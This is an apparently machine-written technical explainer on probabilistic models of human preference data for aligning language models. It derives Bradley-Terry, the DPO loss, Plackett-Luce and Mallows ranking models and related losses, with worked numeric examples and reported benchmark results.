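# Probabilistic models of human preference data for language model alignment

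## Preference data, the Bradley-Terry model and the normalising constant

Preference learning is the part of a language model's training that uses records of which answers people preferred to adjust the model. Developers do this after training the model to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A record that someone picked one answer over another does not show how much better it was, so developers use a probability model to turn such choices into a training signal. They assume that each answer has a hidden quality, specify how likely each choice would be given those qualities, and look for the qualities that make the recorded choices most probable. The usual model is the one R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Other models describe whole rankings, account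 for near-identical answers, allow circular preferences, or give the chance that one answer is the best of all possible answers. Some of these require a sum over every text a language model could write, which no computer can calculate directly.

### Pairs, rankings and scores

Let x denote a prompt and y a response to it. The response space is the set of all token sequences that could answer x, where a token is a word or part of a word. A language model, called a policy in this setting and written π(y|x), assigns a probability to every sequence in that space. The reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good y is as a response to x. Nobody observes rewards, so developers have to infer them from people's choices between responses.

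*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preference data. A model that has already learned to imitate good answers writes two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Each record holds the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for winner) and the other response y_l. A classifier can also do the labelling. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a small model complete each of 25,000 film review openings four times, then used a sentiment classifier to label the six possible pairs of completions for each opening.

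The criteria labellers use also vary. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, consists of conversations with two alternatives for the assistant's last reply. The label marks the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless reply in the other half (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning*).

Most preference datasets hold one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, though the format extends to several ranked responses (*Preference Packing*, 2026). Labellers can also give scores, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops training losses that use ratings as well as choices.

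### The Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that response y₁ beats response y₂ depends only on their two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by one, the response with the higher reward is preferred with probability 0.731, and if they differ by two, with probability 0.881. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

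To fit the model, developers train a neural network to output rewards and minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the recorded pairs. Rewards that minimise this loss are a maximum likelihood estimate: they make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the network puts the winner two units ahead, the pair costs 0.127. If it puts the loser two units ahead, the pair costs 2.127, and training pushes hard to correct it.

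Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about annotators behind the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a fixed true value. An annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions (bell-like curves with a longer right tail) of the same width, the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed biases give a different formula, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. The logistic version is popular partly because it is convenient.

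Sun and colleagues also point out that reward datasets contain very few comparisons per response. On the chatbot arena they describe, where people compare whole models, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward dataset, each response is compared with only one other, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward modelling works with so few only because the network takes the text as input and generalises from each pair to similar responses.

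### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, developers want a policy that earns a lot of it. Pure maximisation would put all the probability on a single top-scoring response, a failure that Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model:

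maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π means the average over responses sampled from the policy π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and when β is small, the reward dominates.

The best policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising

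E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β].

The last two terms are the negative logarithm of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). These weights are positive, but they do not add up to one. Their sum is the normalising constant, also called the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each weight by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

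and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at π = π*. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule: the reference policy is the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

The formula also makes π* an energy-based model, a distribution obtained by exponentiating scores and dividing by their normalising constant. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) writes such a model as exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is the energy and low energy means high probability. It calls the version with a base distribution in front a residual energy-based model. For π*, the base distribution is π_ref and the energy is −r/β.

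Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response, so that the policy's probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 sequences of exactly 100 tokens, and responses can also be shorter or longer. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β = 1.

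| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | exp(r) | exp(r) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.154 | 1 | 11.107 | 1 |

Training moves probability away from A, which is the worst response but the most likely one under the reference policy. On the penalised objective, π* scores log Z = 0.768 and the reference policy scores 0.5. A policy that always answers C scores −0.303, because a penalty of log 10 = 2.303 is subtracted from its reward of 2.

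C beats A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.731, but the optimal policy produces B slightly more often than C. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the rule behind this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*: the log-odds between two responses under π* equal their log-odds under π_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. B is three times as likely as C under the reference policy. With β = 1, C's reward advantage of one multiplies its odds against B by e, about 2.718, which is not quite enough to offset that ratio. With β = 0.5, the factor would be e² and C would take 66 per cent of the probability.

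### How DPO gets rid of the constant

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs without ever computing Z(x), and called it Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They take the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the log-ratio reward. The second is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities need only the difference of two rewards, and in that difference the unknown term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

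r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x)

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The policy now also serves as the reward model, and it can be fitted without reinforcement learning. In the example, the log-ratio rewards of A, B and C are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. Each is log Z below the true reward, so the gap between C and A is still 2. The missing constant does not matter here, because rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would lead to the same preferences and the same π*.

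The term β log Z(x) cancels only when the loss uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts as well, but in those comparisons β log Z(x₁) and β log Z(x₂) do not cancel. The term also remains in a loss that uses the reward of a single response.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but the penalised objective also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Stretching the rewards from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 10, 20 keeps the order but gives C nearly all the probability.

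Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only where π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly, as it does for B and C in the example. They are right that DPO can then leave the policy favouring the response that people like less, because the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference policy and can fall without reversing that preference. But the cancellation of Z(x) does not depend on their condition. If C wins 73.1 per cent of its comparisons with B, the expected DPO loss for that pair is lowest at exactly the odds that π* gives. Their condition fails when the optimum of the penalised objective itself does not favour the response people prefer.

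### Two constants that look alike

The example's last two columns belong to a different distribution, which also comes from exponentiating rewards and dividing by a sum. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, define it as

p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x, y′)),

the probability that people would rate y the best of all responses. They add a footnote warning readers not to confuse p with a policy. A policy gives the chance that a model writes y, and p gives the chance that y comes out on top.

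The policy's normalising constant, Z(x), weights each term by π_ref and equals 2.154 in the example. The constant of the preference distribution is an unweighted sum, equal to 11.107. Pairwise preferences follow from the preference distribution, where 0.665/(0.665 + 0.090) gives the correct value, 0.881. The same calculation on π* gives 0.552, because π* combines people's preference for C with the low probability that π_ref assigns to it.

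The difference grows with the response space. If we add a thousand strings of gibberish to the example, each with a reward of −3, and the reference policy would write any of them less than once in a million tries, Z stays at 2.154 to three decimals. The unweighted sum rises from 11.1 to 60.9, and the chance that C is the best response drops from 0.665 to 0.121. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's own responses, so it is finite if rewards have an upper bound, and one can try to estimate it by sampling from that policy. The unweighted sum runs over infinitely many responses, so it is finite only if the rewards of the bad ones fall fast enough.

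### What fitting recovers when the assumptions fail

So far we have assumed that the rewards exist. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead start with an arbitrary collection of triples (x, y_w, y_l) and ask when Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce it.

The triples determine how often y wins when it is compared with y′. Rewards can match all these frequencies if and only if there is one positive function h such that the odds of y over y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for every pair in the data. The reward is then log h. In the example, the odds of C over B and of B over A are both e, so the odds of C over A must be e². No set of rewards would fit if annotators chose C over A only 60 per cent of the time, or if their preferences formed a cycle.

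Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, for example when a developer samples winners from a good model and losers from a bad one. The reward is then the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. They warn against data in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then strongly dependent.

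When the condition fails, training still converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model, which Pukdee and colleagues call the KL projection. This is because the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the true and modelled win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Suppose C beats B and B beats A 73.1 per cent of the time, but C beats A only 60 per cent of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit spaces the rewards 0.465 apart. It predicts 61 per cent for the two neighbouring pairs and 72 per cent for C against A, so it is wrong on all three. If four fifths of the comparisons are between C and A, the spacing shrinks to 0.247 even though the preferences are the same, and a policy trained on these rewards would change too.

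To check the projection, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of synthetic comparisons among 16 items. The first set followed the Bradley-Terry model. They distorted the second so that no rewards could fit it, but kept the closest rewards the same. After 131,072 comparisons, both networks had come near those rewards. Their predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 points on the second.

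Even a correct model needs enough data, and whether the data are enough depends partly on margin and connectivity. The margin is the reward gap between two responses, and a wider margin takes a larger estimation error to reverse. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data determine the reward differences that matter at test time. It is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the pairs that annotators saw and still disagree on the responses that developers care about. Hong and colleagues stress that if some response never appears in any comparison, the maximum likelihood estimate is not even unique. In the synthetic experiments, connectivity fell when the losing responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when it was high.

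Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on prompts from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, using new labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
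| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but still does better than the two safety-focused datasets, which margin alone would not predict. But four datasets provide only limited evidence. The evaluation also favoured UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

### Pooling people who disagree

A poor fit often arises because the choices come from different people, or from people following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled choices ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. The proof assumes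 unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users come from richer families and lose one unit of value from reading an irrelevant paragraph, while the other 20 per cent gain ten. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer without it, so that answer gets the higher fitted reward.

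If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every alternative, the fitted order agrees with the order of average values. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case where the majority favours the alternative with the higher average value in every pair, and the fitted order is still wrong. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. Least-squares regression on numerical scores does recover the averages, which is a reason to collect scores, provided people use the scale in the same way.

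One test used HH-RLHF, whose labels were collected under two instructions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It compared reward models trained on each half of the data and on the whole, using jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on all the data for 25.1 per cent. The intermediate result is what one would expect from averaging over two aims, but it does not show that the averaging follows the Borda count rather than some other rule.

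In practice, pairs are rarely sampled uniformly. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts which of twelve outcomes a simulated robot push will have. A truthful judge compared two candidate outcomes and named the one closer to what had happened. Most candidates came from the model's own predictions, and under that sampling the best Bradley-Terry fit ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Bradley-Terry training also made an initially accurate model move 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the condition at hand, because an outcome can win comparisons by resembling the true one even if it is unlikely itself. Training on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the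 judge's rule kept the shift to 1.4 points or less. Shi and colleagues tested one task and one small model, but they had calculated the distorted end point before training, using only the true outcome frequencies, the choice of pairs and the judge's rule.

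## Ranked lists: the Plackett-Luce and Mallows models

Annotators can judge more than two responses at a time. They might order the whole list, pick only the best response, or rank the best k and leave the rest unordered (a top-k ranking). Two classic probability models for such data are the Plackett-Luce model, which works with rewards as Bradley-Terry does, and the Mallows model, which uses only the order of the responses.

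### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response on the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, call this repeated selection. Each pick follows the multinomial logit model, under which the chance of picking y from a set S is

P(y | S) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_{y′ in S} exp(r(x, y′))

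When S contains two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds between two responses are the same whatever else S contains, a property known as Luce's choice axiom. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of its picks.

In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, C comes first with probability 0.665, as before. B then beats A with probability 0.731, so the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The reverse ranking, A, B, C, has probability 0.090 × 0.269 = 0.024.

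The multinomial logit is a random utility model, one in which annotators pick the response with the highest total of reward and random noise. The independent Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry formula gives the multinomial logit for any number of responses. To see why, write u_i = r_i + ε_i for the total of response i, where the noise ε_i falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Now let T_i = e^(−u_i), so that the highest total has the smallest T. The chance that T_i exceeds t works out as exp(−e^(r_i) t). This makes T_i an exponential waiting time, the time until an event that happens at a constant rate of e^(r_i). Response i wins if its event comes first, and the probability of that is

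∫₀^∞ e^(r_i) exp(−t Σ_j e^(r_j)) dt = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

Exponential waiting times are also memoryless, so after the first event, the remaining waits have the same distributions as they did at the start. Sorting all the totals once therefore gives the same distribution over rankings as repeated selection with new noise at every pick. Ragain and Ugander note that the two procedures give different distributions under other kinds of noise. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, whose choice probabilities have no such simple formula.

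Ragain and Ugander compared Plackett-Luce with more flexible choice models on rankings from sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. The flexible models predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce did, but predicted later places much better. The rewards that explain a first pick may therefore explain the second and third less well.

### Training a policy on rankings

Developers can turn Plackett-Luce into a training loss by the same method as DPO. The log-ratio reward g(y) differs from the full reward by an unknown term, β log Z(x). When the rewards are exponentiated, this term becomes a factor of Z(x)^β in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of a pick's probability, so it cancels at every stage. In the example, the exponentials of the log-ratio rewards are 0.464, 1.261 and 3.428, and C's share of the total is still 0.665.

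For a ranking y₁, …, y_K from best to worst, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

Σ_i [ −g(y_i) + log Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(g(y_j)) ]

With K = 2, this is the DPO loss. The remaining sums cover only the listed responses. For five responses, they have five, four, three and two terms, which take almost no computation once the model has calculated the five probabilities. The hard-to-compute constant would reappear only if the list contained every possible response.

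### Splitting or cutting a ranking

Most developers who collect rankings don't use them whole. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but split each one into all its pairs (Tang and Feng, *Beyond Pairwise*, 2025). Many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst.

Breaking a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent, but they are not. If C ranks above B and B ranks above A, C must also rank above A. In the example, the three pairwise probabilities for the ranking C, B, A multiply to 0.471, and the products for all six rankings add up to 0.873. The remaining 0.127 is the probability of the two possible cycles, which no ranking can contain. A proper likelihood would divide each product by 0.873, a sum that depends on the rewards. Repeated selection avoids this problem because its ranking probabilities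 add up to one for any choice model, as Ragain and Ugander prove.

If Plackett-Luce is correct, each pair still follows Bradley-Terry, so training on all the pairs recovers the right rewards with enough data. But Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) point out in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that this uses the data less efficiently.

Keeping only the best and worst responses discards the annotator's judgement of the others and distorts the rewards. C comes first and A last with probability 0.486, and the reverse happens with probability 0.024, so C wins 95 per cent of the best-and-worst pairs made up of A and C. In ordinary comparisons, C beats A only 88 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the best-and-worst pairs would therefore place C three units above A instead of two. This preserves their order but affects the penalised objective, which depends on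 the size of the gaps.

### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking μ₀ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

P(μ) = φ^d(μ₀, μ) / Σ_μ′ φ^d(μ₀, μ′)

Here d is a distance between rankings, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how widely the rankings scatter. When φ is near 0, almost everyone gives the central ranking, and when it is near 1, all rankings are about equally likely. The normalising constant is a sum over all permutations of the items, which has 120 terms for five items and over 3.6 million for ten.

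The usual distance is Kendall's, which counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. With this distance the constant has a closed form. Suppose that m items remain to be placed. Placing the best of them next creates no reversed pairs, placing the second best creates one, and so on up to m − 1, so this step contributes a factor of 1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1). Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives

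(1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1))

For three items and φ = 0.5, the constant is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. Adding up the weights of the six rankings directly gives the same number, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125.

Tang and Feng use a different distance, the reverse major index (RMJ). For each adjacent pair of items in the opposite order from the central ranking, it adds the number of items ranked below the pair's first item. The table shows both versions of the Mallows model, with central ranking C, B, A and φ = 0.5, next to Plackett-Luce.

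| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Kendall distance | Mallows, Kendall | RMJ distance | Mallows, RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.486 | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |
| C, A, B | 0.179 | 1 | 0.190 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.216 | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.095 |
| B, A, C | 0.029 | 2 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.190 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 | 2 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.095 |
| A, B, C | 0.024 | 3 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.048 |

The RMJ distance looks odd, since it puts B, A, C closer to the centre than B, C, A. Its advantage appears when annotators see only some of the items, as they always do with language model responses. The probability of a choice from a short list is then a sum over every full ranking that agrees with the choice. Under Kendall's distance, the result depends on items that nobody showed the annotator: C beats A with probability 0.762 because B lies between them, and the figure would be 0.667 if B did not exist. Under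 the RMJ distance, the better item of any pair wins with probability 1/(1 + φ) = 0.667, whatever else exists. For a set S of n responses, the chance of choosing y is

φ^d(y, S) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1))

where d(y, S) is the number of responses in S that the central ranking places above y. Tang and Feng chose this distance because the other Mallows models have no comparable formula.

### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

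Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) trains the policy by maximum likelihood under a model of choices or top-k rankings, with log-ratio rewards in place of the true ones. DPO is the special case with two responses and the Bradley-Terry model.

For Mallows-RMJ, the negative log-likelihood of a choice is −log φ(x) times the distance, plus a constant that does not involve the policy. Ragain and Ugander cite a proof that finding the best central ranking exactly under Kendall's distance is NP-hard for four or more input rankings. RCPO avoids such a search by ordering responses by their log-ratio reward under the policy, highest first, and using that order as the central ranking. Z(x) cancels because only comparisons between responses to the same prompt matter. Counting misplaced responses gives a step function with no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step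 with the logistic function σ. They estimate φ(x) from the model's uncertainty about the next token, which gives more weight to prompts where the model is confident.

The table gives the losses, where n is the number of responses, g_w is the log-ratio reward of the best response, and c is −log φ(x).

| Feedback | Multinomial logit | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | −log σ(g_w − g_l) | c σ(g_l − g_w) |
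| Best of n | −log[exp(g_w) / Σ_i exp(g_i)] | c Σ_{i ≠ w} σ(g_i − g_w) |
| Top k of n | the loss above, summed over the first k picks | c [Σ_{i < k} (n − i) σ(g_{i+1} − g_i) + Σ_{j > k} σ(g_j − g_k)] |

The losses in the two columns treat large errors differently. Suppose the policy's reward for the losing response in a pair is four units higher than for the winning one. DPO multiplies its correction by 0.98, whereas the Mallows loss multiplies it by 0.018, before the factor c. The Mallows loss corrects most strongly when the two rewards are nearly equal. This limits the harm from a wrong label, but a policy that ranks a pair badly wrong also gets little correction.

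Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model wrote its own five responses to every prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked them, so the rankings do not come directly from people. The pairwise methods trained on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses.

Two benchmarks measured the results, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and gives the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's, both raw and corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and compares answers with an older GPT-4's. The scores for Llama are percentages.

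| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| SimPO, best and worst | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 ranking | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
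| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Multinomial logit, top 2 of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

SimPO is a pairwise method that uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and needs no reference policy. Seven other baselines scored below DPO on all three measures.

The top-2 Mallows method beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval score but by only 0.7 on the length-corrected score, which suggests that much of the gain comes from longer answers. SimPO leads on the corrected score. About two thirds of the raw gain comes from replacing the DPO loss with the Mallows loss on the same pairs, without using ranked lists. The clearest evidence for using lists is the multinomial logit's 48.1 against DPO's 40.2, because these two losses differ only in how many responses they use. Adding the second-ranked choice to the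 multinomial logit did not improve the result further.

Training on all the pairs from the top-2 rankings took 11.5 hours and gave worse results than training on only the best and worst responses, which took 1.5 hours. The ranked methods took 3.5 hours. The full set of pairs includes the best-and-worst pair, so inefficient use of the data cannot explain the drop. It also includes pairs of responses with similar quality, whose order is less certain.

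With the Mallows loss and five responses, longer rankings improved the results only up to the top two. The raw AlpacaEval score was 51.2 when only the best response was ranked, 53.0 for the top two, 52.6 for the top three and 51.1 for the top four. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise.

On the other two models, they compared the top-2 Mallows method with DPO and SimPO.

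| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 46.7 | 31.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 54.1 | 47.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemma, DPO | 58.0 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Gemma, Mallows-RMJ top 2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral, untrained | 14.5 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 26.3 | 30.1 | 19.3 |
| Mistral, DPO | 23.3 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Mistral, Mallows-RMJ top 2 | 29.6 | 37.6 | 16.9 |

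The ranked method has the best raw AlpacaEval score on both models, but DPO has the best length-controlled score on Gemma, and SimPO has the best Arena-Hard score on Mistral. The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, the top-2 method's lead over DPO disappeared on Llama (25.8 against 25.9), but it still led by 1.6 points on Gemma.

### Ranked f-divergence losses

Haldar and colleagues drop the explicit choice model. They treat high-ranked responses as samples from one distribution and low-ranked responses as samples from another, and train the policy to tell the two apart. The loss estimates an f-divergence between them, a measure of difference that averages a convex function f of the ratio of their probabilities. The KL divergence is one example, and total variation, half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, is another. For five responses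 and total variation, their weights give the loss

−0.200 σ(g₁) − 0.130 σ(g₂) − 0.035 σ(g₃) + 0.093 σ(g₄) + 0.272 σ(g₅)

Training raises the first three log-ratio rewards and lowers the last two, with the most weight on the extremes.

Unlike the losses above, this one uses each log-ratio reward by itself, so Z(x) does not cancel. Haldar and colleagues prove that the optimal log-ratio rewards never reverse the true order of two responses, but they assume that some policy can reach the optimum exactly. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so exp(g/β) must average one over the reference policy's responses. The optimum of the loss need not meet that condition.

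Haldar and colleagues tested their method, f-RPO, on base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Four models of different strengths wrote five responses per prompt, and the Skywork reward model ranked them. The researchers kept only prompts where neighbouring responses in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 in reward. This left 2,279 prompts, of which 1,675 were used for training. The table gives the percentage of each trained model's AlpacaEval answers that beat the same model's answers from before training.

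| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

Both f-RPO losses outperform the two ranking models on every base model, and Mallows outperforms Plackett-Luce each time, in line with Tang and Feng's results. But untrained base models are a weak baseline because they often repeat the question or produce nonsense.

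A second test compared training on pairs with training on rankings for the same number of steps. It used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the policy's probabilities ordered five held-out responses the way the reward model did, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the value expected by chance.

| Loss | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
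| Plackett-Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

Moving from pairs to rankings adds at most 0.014, much less than changing the loss does. On the 7B model, the Plackett-Luce loss was still the best at identifying the top response, with 30.5 per cent correct, compared with 28.4 per cent for total variation and 20 per cent for guessing.

### Unreliable rankings

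Haldar and colleagues removed close calls from their data, but most developers have to train on rankings that contain some mistakes. Wu and colleagues guard against such mistakes with a loss that assumes the recorded ranking may be wrong with probability ρ, and that the true one is then whichever ranking the current policy fits worst:

(1 − ρ) × loss of the recorded ranking + ρ × loss of the worst ranking

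Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking under Plackett-Luce always runs from the lowest current score to the highest, so it can be found by sorting the K responses instead of checking all K! possible orders. In the example, the recorded ranking C, B, A has a loss of 0.721 and the worst ranking, A, B, C, has a loss of 3.721. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.871. The worst-case term discourages the policy from assigning too much probability to any one order.

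In their experiments, Wu and colleagues corrupted UltraFeedback rankings of four responses in two ways. Near-tie noise swaps the two neighbours with the closest scores, and top-rank noise moves a lower response into first place. They then tested the models on clean rankings, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

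| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie noise in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie noise in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank noise in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank noise in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

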